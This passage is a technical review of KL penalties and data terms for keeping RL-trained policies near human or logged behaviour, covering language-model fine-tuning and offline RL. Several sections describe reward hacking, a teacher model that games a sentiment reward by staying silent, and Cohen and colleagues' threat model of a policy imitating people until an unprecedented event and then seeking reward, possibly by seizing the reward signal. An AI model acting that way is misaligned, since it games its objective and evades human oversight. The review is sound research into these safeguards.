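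Most of this difference comes from the direction of KL. If the developer used forward KL toward the reference model instead of the dataset, C would still get 0.89 at γ = 0.1, because a probability of 0.0001 adds almost nothing to a forward KL average. Reverse KL toward the data distribution would rule C out at any strength. But reverse KL requires the anchor's probability for each of the policy's outputs, and a list of examples doesn't provide that, so the developer would first have to fit a model to the data.

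The protection also depends on the highest reward earned by any output in the dataset. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that missing outputs get no probability if some output in the anchor's support earns the highest possible reward. Suppose one example in 10,000 is an honest answer, D, that earns the same reward of 1 as the hack. At γ = 0.1, D gets the 0.89 and C gets nothing. If D earns 0.99 instead, all but about 0.001 of that probability returns to C. The protection is therefore more dependable when a program awards at most one point and the dataset includes correct answers. It is less dependable with a learned reward model, which may score some strange output slightly above every human example.

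*ARMOR* (2026) shows in a real training run that a reference penalty can fail to restore outputs that a model has stopped producing. The paper anchored a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to its own best checkpoint and measured KL in both directions. Raising the penalty weight β sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly. The stronger penalty kept the policy's answers close to what the checkpoint might write, but did little to bring back other lines of reasoning that the policy had stopped using.

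Shan and colleagues report results that seem to be the opposite of the three-output example. In a small simulation, the policy with forward KL mostly stayed near the data, while the policy with reverse KL produced many unfamiliar, high-reward outputs. On a simulated walking task, average return rose by 75% with forward KL and fell by 89% with reverse KL.

Their training method explains much of this. It trains the policy on pairs of recorded actions, one preferred over the other, and never draws new outputs from the policy to reward them. In the reverse KL version, the reference model only contributes a fixed number to the loss for each pair. The loss can therefore fall while both recorded actions become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the worse one falls more. The forward KL version directly raises the likelihood of the recordings. The experiment therefore supports a data term for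 training on recorded pairs, but provides little evidence about a reverse KL penalty measured on the policy's own outputs.

### Whether forward KL keeps outputs diverse

Many researchers expect forward KL to keep a model's outputs varied. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL for the loss of variety in reward training and call forward KL the ideal solution. But they mean forward KL as the whole objective, measured from a target that already favours high rewards. Minimising it would make the policy match that target, including all its good answers.

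A data term is traded off against a separate reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of the combined objective is not the gradient of forward KL toward any fixed target. The usual intuition that forward KL makes a model cover every kind of output therefore doesn't carry over. Every output in the anchor keeps a positive probability, but it can be very small.

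When two answers earn equal rewards, L − r(y) is the same for both, so their relative odds don't change. In the earlier mathematics example, a data term of any strength would leave the common method nine times as likely as the rare one, just as the reference penalty does.

When rewards differ, the best answer in the data gets a probability of at least 1 − γ/g, where g is the gap between its reward and the next highest, provided no output missing from the data has a higher reward. With γ at 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, that is at least 99%. As the gap grows, though, probability shifts to the best answer more gradually under forward KL than under reverse KL. If one answer starts at 10% and all the others share a lower reward, it needs a reward advantage of about 90 times γ to reach 99% under forward KL, but only about 7 times β under reverse KL.

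*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for strategies, meaning groups of answers that training tends to reinforce together. A fixed KL penalty cannot stop the optimum from concentrating on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. In the paper's experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under both penalties, as it did without one.

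GX-Chen and colleagues also tried forward KL on their task of writing either 1 or 2. As with reverse KL, the model kept producing both answers only after they changed the reward with MARA, their method for making good answers equally likely. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer with forward KL, more than with reverse KL. This comparison did not include forward KL with the original reward, so it does not show what forward KL achieves alone.

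The best evidence for forward KL comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write SQL database queries. Before training, the model answered each question eight times. Questions with at least six correct answers went into a set to preserve, and the rest went into a set to improve. Training then maximised reward on the set to improve, with no penalty, and minimised forward KL on stored correct answers to the set to preserve.

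The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. With 16 attempts, a question counts as correct if any attempt is correct, so the score falls when a model loses alternative solutions. The mathematics column averages scores on six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts at each question.

| Training | SQL, one attempt | SQL, 16 attempts | Other SQL benchmark, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
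| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| With reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| With forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Reverse and forward KL did about equally well on the benchmark used for training. Forward KL was better on the other SQL benchmark, and it preserved mathematical ability that the model lost under the other methods.

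These results are compatible with the mathematics because the method applies reward and forward KL to different questions. On a question in the set to preserve, no reward pulls the policy away, so the optimum is the distribution of stored correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues instead analyse a reward and a penalty that compete on the same prompt. The experiment is good evidence for rehearsing old answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the forward KL version also singled out questions the model could already answer.

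One further run applied both terms to every question, using Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of forward KL. Its score on the training benchmark rose to 76.6% with 16 attempts, slightly above the original model's, but with one attempt it was 57.4%, below GRPO without a penalty. A strong enough anchor on the same questions can therefore preserve variety, but in this run it limited how much the model learned from the reward.

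### Practical limits

A data term has no direct gradient on an output outside the dataset. Raising the likelihood of the examples lowers the combined probability of everything else, because probabilities add up to one. But the dataset contains no information about which missing outputs are harmful, and no direct information about prompts it lacks, although a network may generalise from similar ones. The reference penalty applies to every answer the policy writes during training. If the hack in the three-output example reached a probability of 0.89, the penalty for each use would be 9.1 times β.

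Small datasets bring a risk of memorisation. In the formula, p_D is the distribution of human outputs, but training only has a finite list of examples. A policy that reproduces the list and gives no probability to a good paraphrase would optimise the data term taken alone. Repeated training on a short list can push a large network toward such a policy. Li, Zhou and colleagues offer memorisation as one explanation for the poor single-attempt score when they anchored every question. If a question had only one stored correct answer, the model could satisfy both the reward and the anchor by copying it.

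Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate using directions such as "north" and was then tested with "left" and "right". Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples alone, cut the model's accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The supervised run had no reward to counter memorisation, so a policy trained with both a reward and the dataset penalty might do better.

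The data term also preserves errors in the dataset. Suppose a mathematics dataset has the same mix of answers as the reference model in the earlier example, with 70% wrong. Under the same rewards, the optimal model still answers wrongly 6.8% of the time at γ = 0.1 and 0.7% of the time at γ = 0.01, so errors shrink roughly in proportion to γ. Under the reference penalty, they shrink exponentially as β falls. Developers can remove known errors from the dataset first, but this is harder when nobody can check the examples or when the data record the actions of unskilled demonstrators.

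With a data term, developers don't need to hold a second model in memory. The reference penalty requires the frozen model to process every answer the policy writes. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, that copy takes about 14 gigabytes. A data term needs only the examples and the computation to train on them. Even when the anchor is the old model, developers can store its answers before training and then unload it. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared this approach, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a version that kept the reference model running. The two performed similarly, but training with stored answers was considerably faster.

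## When the human anchor is a model fitted to human behaviour

Many methods meant to keep a policy close to human behaviour instead anchor it to an imitation policy, because recordings of people don't supply the probabilities that reverse KL needs. Such anchors have worked well in Diplomacy and simulated driving, and cloned policies are common on benchmarks for learning control from logged data.

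A model fitted to human behaviour only estimates what people would do. If it gives some probability to things people never do, the penalty is too weak. If it is overconfident in situations its data don't cover, the penalty is too strong there and pulls the fine-tuned model toward the wrong actions.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Fitting the imitation policy to human data makes KL(human || imitator) small, and the reference penalty then keeps KL(policy || imitator) small. The developer wants to limit KL(policy || human), but this can be large even when the other two are small, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

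Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove this with an example that has two outcomes. Suppose a human never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the policy each take it 1% of the time. Then

KL(human || imitator) = ln( 1/0.99 ) = 0.01

KL(policy || imitator) = 0

KL(policy || human) = infinity.

A better fit could reduce the 1% to any smaller positive number, and the last value would still be infinite.

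A policy can take an action far more often than the imitator it is anchored to. If the imitator gives a small probability δ to an action that people never take, its fitting loss rises by only about δ per example. A policy that always takes that action incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/δ). If δ is 1 in 22,000, the error adds less than 0.00005 to the fitting loss, and the policy can take the action every time with a KL penalty of about 10 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms).

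A data term doesn't require an imitator, but it limits KL(human || policy) rather than KL(policy || human). In the example, a policy trained on the human's choices could still take the forbidden action 1% of the time. KL(human || policy) would then be only about 0.01, while KL(policy || human) would still be infinite.

### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for reward-seeking

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would make this kind of error. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could be producing the human's behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts the human's actions. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Nobody can compute this exactly, but it is a standard mathematical model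 of careful, open-minded prediction.

The argument starts from situations unlike any in the imitator's data, where the data does not rule out some actions that the human would never take, so the imitator must give them some probability. A policy trained for reward can find those actions and take them much more often. Earning as much reward as possible is also a simple behaviour that a short program can describe, and an imitator that favours short programs gives simple behaviours more probability than complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues also assume that coming close to the maximum reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to keep the reward high might be to take control of the reward signal.

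Their main theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total KL from the imitator, measured in bits, stays below

K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d.

The K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and d is the fixed length of the code for a search procedure and a few conditions. The target is a number that determines when the search stops. It combines the desired reward with the probability the imitator assigns to everything that has happened so far, and its length is the hardest part of the bound to estimate. The theorem holds regardless of how safely the humans behaved.

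The proof takes any program that predicts the human and adds an instruction to search for a high-reward policy and follow it once the event has happened. If the addition is Δ bits long, the new program starts with 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot favour either. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking a probability of about 2^(−Δ). A policy that switches to reward-seeking incurs a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

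If Δ were 20, reward-seeking would have a probability of about one in a million under the imitator, and a policy could switch to it with a divergence of 20 bits, or 14 nats. Real code for a search would be much longer, so the switch may exceed the limit for a single conversation. But over a long period of operation, an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token accumulates 10,000 nats per million tokens, and it can leave them unused by imitating people until the event occurs.

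More demonstrations don't change the formula and help only because the events that have yet to happen become harder to describe, which occurs extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses reaching a particular time step as the event. Reaching the billionth step, for example, is unprecedented until it happens and takes few symbols to describe, and there is always a later step that is also easy to describe. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

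Replacing KL with another measure of distance could make things worse. Total variation distance is based on the plain differences between two sets of probabilities. If a developer limits it, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the anchor is a perfect copy of the human. A limit on KL at least rules out any outcome that has zero probability under the anchor. The chi-squared divergence would be about a million for the switch that has a KL divergence of 14 nats, but it would also be large for useful behaviour that is unlikely under the imitator.

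Training on the human data directly would not avoid this problem. The dataset contains no examples from after an unprecedented event, so this training would not penalise a policy that copies people until such an event and seeks reward afterwards. A penalty for diverging from the imitator would at least penalise the switch.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model not yet trained to follow instructions. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. A small trained network wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's next-token probabilities. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

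An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the teacher a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of those four because the teacher had learned too little.

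With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silent turns, and staying silent after that used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its budget on trying to stay silent but could not do so reliably.

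GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with less reward training.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher, since more of the conversation came after the switch. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average KL per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

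They also argue that the teacher was further from real people than from Mixtral. Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", though this is a guess about human behaviour. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, in which transcripts with blank turns may be more common than silent teachers are in classrooms.

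*ARMOR* describes a similar mechanism in mathematics training, where a policy can collapse onto "shortcut" answers without a high penalty if the reference model already produces them. The problem comes from optimising against the imitator, because reward training can find and reinforce behaviours that would rarely appear in samples from it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

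A data term would have more effect here than after an unprecedented event, because recorded lessons contain replies to shy students. But if the data term were weak, silence could still have most of the probability.

### How far the theory applies to neural networks

The experiment supports most of the argument. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the policy amplified it with little penalty, as the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that a behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since the highest-reward behaviour in this task happened to be easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they call their reliance on an unrealistic learning algorithm the main limitation of the negative result.

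There is reason to expect language models to behave somewhat like the ideal imitator, because they train on the same kind of prediction loss that it does well on. Cohen and colleagues also cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But the theorem doesn't specify how much probability a particular network assigns to reward-seeking, and a network can be badly overconfident where the ideal imitator would be uncertain. The result is most useful as a reason not to expect better prediction alone to make the penalty safe.

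On a LessWrong page about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter raised a different objection, suggesting that if an agent can work out what earns reward in a new situation, an imitator can probably work out what normal behaviour looks like there too. Another replied that predictions of reward may generalise better than predictions of behaviour. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to say which intermediate steps a human would have taken. If that is right, the gap between how well a policy predicts reward and how well an imitator predicts people will be widest on the hardest tasks, where developers most want the policy to outperform people.

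### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as the anchor, the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it, rather than averaging over the models. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

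Suppose two models of a teacher remain plausible and have equal weight.

| Teacher's next turn | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| A question | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Silence | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the human | – | – | – | 20% |

A reward-seeking policy can amplify the 5% probability that the average assigns to silence. The pessimistic imitator assigns silence zero probability because one plausible model does.

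A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the minimum can never exceed the human's own probability for any action. It follows that

KL(policy || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy || human),

so a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. This closes the gap left by the missing triangle inequality. The true policy stays among the plausible models throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. A small α therefore makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also keeps more models in play and leads to more requests for help.

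The 2021 paper proves that these requests become rarer. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · ( 24/w + 12 ).

A toy example shows how loose this bound is. The imitator had to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with 531,441 possible models of a human travel agent, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If the models begin with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

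The guarantee also requires the true human policy to be one of the models under consideration, which is unrealistic for real people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method well for a large network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in that direction, but they hesitate to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible without good reason to think it covers every important possibility. If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability and no policy can stay close to it, so the policy must be free to refuse to act and a person must be available to help. Holding a policy close to human behaviour may also limit how far it can surpass people.

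Later work suggests that some drawback of this kind is hard to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner can learn, the rate of asking can fall toward zero while the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone only when its situation is close to one it has already asked about.

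*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a version that developers can run with existing models. The procedure picks one of several models at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with a probability that is high only if enough of the other models are also likely to produce it. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. In its strictest form, the chance of each accepted answer is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. With the two teacher models above, each draw would succeed 80% of the time, so a limit of three draws would leave only 0.8% of cases without an answer. The procedure is much harder to use for long texts, because even harmless language models may have very little overlap in the texts they are likely to produce.

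Asking for help also collects human data in situations where the existing data was uninformative, which a data term on a fixed dataset can't do.

### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

In robotics, the fitted model can fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied policies for simulated robots with a reference penalty toward a cloned policy in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. The clone was a neural network that gave a mean action and a variance for each state. It should have been uncertain in states unlike those in the demonstrations, but its variance collapsed toward zero there, so it was most confident where it had no data.

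This matters because the KL between two bell curves includes the term

(difference in means)² / ( 2 · anchor's variance ).

If the policy's mean action differs from the clone's by 0.5, this term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 1,250 at a variance of 0.0001. The gradient is also inversely proportional to the variance. In unfamiliar states, the penalty therefore pulls the policy hard toward actions that are little better than guesses.

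To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the clone's mean actions, which earned 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and the policy learned badly or stopped learning. At smaller variances, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent.

Several standard fixes failed. Rewarding the clone for varied actions made the collapse less severe, but its variance was still higher near the data than away from it. Averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions. Setting a minimum variance stops the numbers from exploding, but it doesn't distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

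The solution was to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from those recorded in similar states. Its variance grows with distance from the recorded states, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the demonstrations where they exist and leaves it free to explore elsewhere. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, a policy trained with this anchor reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of interaction, while the previous best method needed four times as many.

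In a further test, every anchor had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. The trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, but never more than 20% of the time with variances from neural networks. The improvement therefore came from the Gaussian process's variance, which indicated where the demonstrations were informative. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15.

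The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. With 15,000 steps, each round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12. The experiments also used compact numerical descriptions of the robot's state, and Rudner and colleagues leave images to future work. A Gaussian process can't readily replace a language model. In the locomotion tasks, the demonstrations came from a trained agent rather than people, though the collapse depends on how the clone is fitted, not on who provided the demonstrations.

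Training on the demonstrations directly would avoid this particular failure, because a supervised loss applies only in recorded states and has no fitted variance that could collapse elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues compared their method with two that add such a loss, and theirs did at least as well on the hand tasks and better on locomotion. They argue that the reward and the supervised loss can conflict and make training unstable. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is weak evidence about the choice of anchor alone.

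### When the reward is correct

The missing triangle inequality does much less harm if the reward is accurate. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method that clones an expert and then trains for reward with a penalty toward the clone. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the final policy satisfies

shortfall ≤ expert's shortfall + training error + λ · KL(expert || clone),

where each shortfall is relative to the best possible policy. The proof relies on the fact that the expert's own policy was available to the training process. It would have paid a penalty of only λ · KL(expert || clone), so the policy that wins under the combined objective must earn nearly as much. The bound needs only the direction of KL that cloning makes small. The policy may end up very far from the expert, but with a correct reward that does no harm.

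The paper also proves that KL(expert || clone) falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the trial runs needed to reach a given accuracy. These results cover problems with a finite number of states and larger problems with a simple linear structure.

The proof requires the clone to give every action some minimum probability. In the finite case, the clone adds one to the count of each action. If an expert chose the same one of four actions on all 96 visits to a state, the clone gives that action 97% and each of the others 1%. In a state the expert never visited, each action gets 25%. This prevents the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found, but it also gives probability to actions the expert never takes, and a policy with a flawed reward can exploit that.

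A data term offers a similar guarantee without a clone. With unlimited demonstrations, no policy can assign them a higher likelihood than the expert's policy. The best policy under the combined objective must therefore earn at least as much reward as the expert, however heavily the data term is weighted.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* extends its analysis to a reward learned from human preferences between pairs of the clone's attempts. The guarantee still holds if there are enough preferences and demonstrations, because the penalty then keeps the policy near the behaviour that people compared. The analysis assumes that those preferences reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If people consistently prefer something the developer doesn't want, more comparisons will only make the reward model fit that preference more accurately.

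## Learning control from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try new actions during training. This suits medicine and driving, where an untrained policy could do harm by experimenting. Most methods keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, because value estimates are unreliable for actions that don't appear in the log. Some penalise divergence from a model fitted to the log, while others add a loss term that trains the policy to reproduce the logged actions.

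### How maximisation finds the errors

Each entry in a log records a state (such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints), an action, a reward and the next state. A network called the critic learns the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the logged next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. A second network, the actor, is the policy itself and learns to choose actions with a high Q.

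Everything in this formula except a′ comes from the log. If the log contains no similar action in a similar state, the critic can only extrapolate. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. Suppose a robot can take five actions in state B, two of which are in the log.

| Action in state B | In the log | True value | Critic's estimate |
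|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | No | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | No | 6 | 12 |

The errors on the unlogged actions average zero, but the actor picks the action with the highest estimate, which is action 5. That action earns 6, while copying the best logged action would have earned 10. The error then spreads to earlier states. Suppose that in state A one action leads to B with no immediate reward, and another is worth 11. With γ at 0.99, the critic's estimate for moving to B is 11.88, so the actor moves to B even though the other action is better.

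In live training, the robot would take action 5, earn 6 and lower its estimate, but offline nothing corrects the mistake. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, note that such errors compound as they spread and can make learning collapse completely. This resembles over-optimising a reward model, with the critic as the flawed proxy.

### A penalty toward a model of the log

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. Penalising divergence from it normally requires fitting a clone to the logged actions. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) introduced a framework called BRAC to compare ways of penalising this divergence.

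BRAC can apply the penalty in two places. In the actor, training maximises Q minus α times the divergence D between the policy and the clone. In the critic, the same penalty also enters the target:

r + γ · ( Q(s′, a′) − α · D(s′) ).

An actor penalty alone covers only divergence in the current state. With the critic penalty, Q also includes penalties for later divergence, so training discourages the policy from entering situations where it would have to diverge from the logged behavior. When D is reverse KL, this works like the reference penalty, with the clone as the reference model. Training uses the policy's actions in states that still come from the log.

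Wu and colleagues partly trained an agent on each of four simulated robots. They recorded five logs per robot, each a million steps long, and added noise to the agent's actions in four of them. They compared four ways of measuring divergence. Two of these, KL and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), used the clone. MMD compares two sets of sampled actions. The other two, a second estimate of KL and the Wasserstein distance, needed no clone because an extra network learned to estimate the divergence directly from samples.

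They also tested two earlier methods. BCQ draws candidate actions from a model of the log, adjusts each one slightly and picks the candidate with the highest Q. BEAR uses MMD and adapts the penalty's strength to meet a target. The table gives the average return over the five logs, and the last four rows use the critic penalty.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
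| Partly trained agent, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| No anchor | below 0 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| Cloning alone | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| MMD, with clone | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, with clone | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, without clone | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
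| Wasserstein, without clone | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |

No measure was best on every robot. The two that didn't use a clone performed about as well as the others but were more sensitive to their settings. Penalising only the actor was usually a little worse. With KL and a clone, for example, it lowered the Walker score from 3,096 to 2,860.

BEAR is based on the argument that a policy should stay within the support of the log but need not match how often each action appears. Wu and colleagues found no benefit from measures designed to do this. They suggest that noise in the logged actions mostly leads the robot into more varied states and adds little variety to the actions within any one state. The distinction between staying within the support and matching frequencies might matter more in smaller problems.

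Tuning made a large difference. For each method and robot, the researchers tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, tested the resulting policies on the simulated robot and kept the best combination. A developer who has only logged data can't run such tests, and couldn't rely on the critic's values instead, because they poorly predicted which policy would do well.

### Imitating the logged actions directly

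Fujimoto and Gu left out the clone. They started from TD3, an algorithm for live training whose actor outputs a single action for each state, π(s). Their version, TD3+BC, looks for the policy with the highest value of

E[ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ],

where the average is over logged states s and logged actions a. If the actor treated its output as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the squared distance would be the negative log-likelihood of the logged action, apart from a constant and a scale factor. TD3+BC therefore uses a data term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that TD3 already reduces overestimation by training two critics and using the smaller of their estimates.

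The balance between the two terms depends on the units of the reward. For an action between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4, but Q could be in the thousands. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / (average of |Q| over the log),

with α at 2.5. If Q has an average size of 500, λ is 0.005, and the first term has an average size of 2.5. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes λ ten times smaller and leaves the balance unchanged. The only other change to TD3 was to rescale each feature of the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

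The method was tested on 15 logs from D4RL, a public collection in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Two of the rival methods were more elaborate. CQL trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the log, and Fisher-BRC builds a model of the log into the critic.

| Method | Total score over 15 logs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 979.3 | 39 minutes |
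| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| CQL | 764.3 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Cloning alone | 595.3 | – |
| BRAC, actor penalty | 284.1 | – |

The BRAC result is weak evidence against fitting a clone. Fujimoto and Gu took the scores from earlier publications rather than running BRAC themselves. On logs of expert behaviour, BRAC scored between −0.2 and 6.6, while cloning alone scored between 56.0 and 111.5. A policy penalised for straying from a good clone should at least come close to the clone's score, so something probably went wrong in training, perhaps the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found in cloned policies.

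Without the imitation term, TD3 did badly on everything except some logs of random behaviour. Setting α to 1 or 4 lowered the score on some tasks. All the offline methods tested, including TD3+BC, also produced policies whose performance varied widely between episodes and depended on exactly when training stopped. This instability matters more offline, where a developer may have to deploy a policy without testing it first.

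In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs in a method called ReBRAC. It applies the squared-distance penalty to both the actor and the critic, with a separate coefficient for each. It also uses deeper networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between the critic's layers. They tuned the penalties of both methods and tested the tuned versions on new random seeds.

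| Method | Locomotion | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

Tarasov and colleagues then removed one feature of ReBRAC at a time to see where its gain came from. The full method averaged 72.2 across all the tasks in this test. Without the actor penalty it averaged 11.4, so staying near the logged actions was essential. The average fell only to 71.5 without the critic penalty, and to 71.6 when both penalties had the same coefficient. Without layer normalisation it fell to 38.0. They cite parallel work in which layer normalisation helped to prevent extreme extrapolation by the critic. Much of ReBRAC's advantage may therefore come from better value estimates, and little from penalising the actor and critic separately.

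### When the average of two good actions is bad

Suppose a log contains drivers avoiding an obstacle. Half steer left, an action of −0.8, and half steer right, an action of 0.8. For a policy that outputs a single action x, the average squared distance to the logged actions is

½ · (x + 0.8)² + ½ · (x − 0.8)² = x² + 0.64.

TD3+BC's imitation penalty is lowest at x = 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle. A turn scores better than going straight only if its Q is higher by more than 0.64/λ. But nobody in the log drove straight, so the critic's value for doing so is an extrapolation.

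Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*, argue that forward KL has a similar fault. It is mode-covering, so when the data contain two groups of actions, it spreads a single bell curve over both groups and the empty space between them. Reverse KL lets the policy settle on one group, but it also rewards the policy for varying its actions, which is risky offline.

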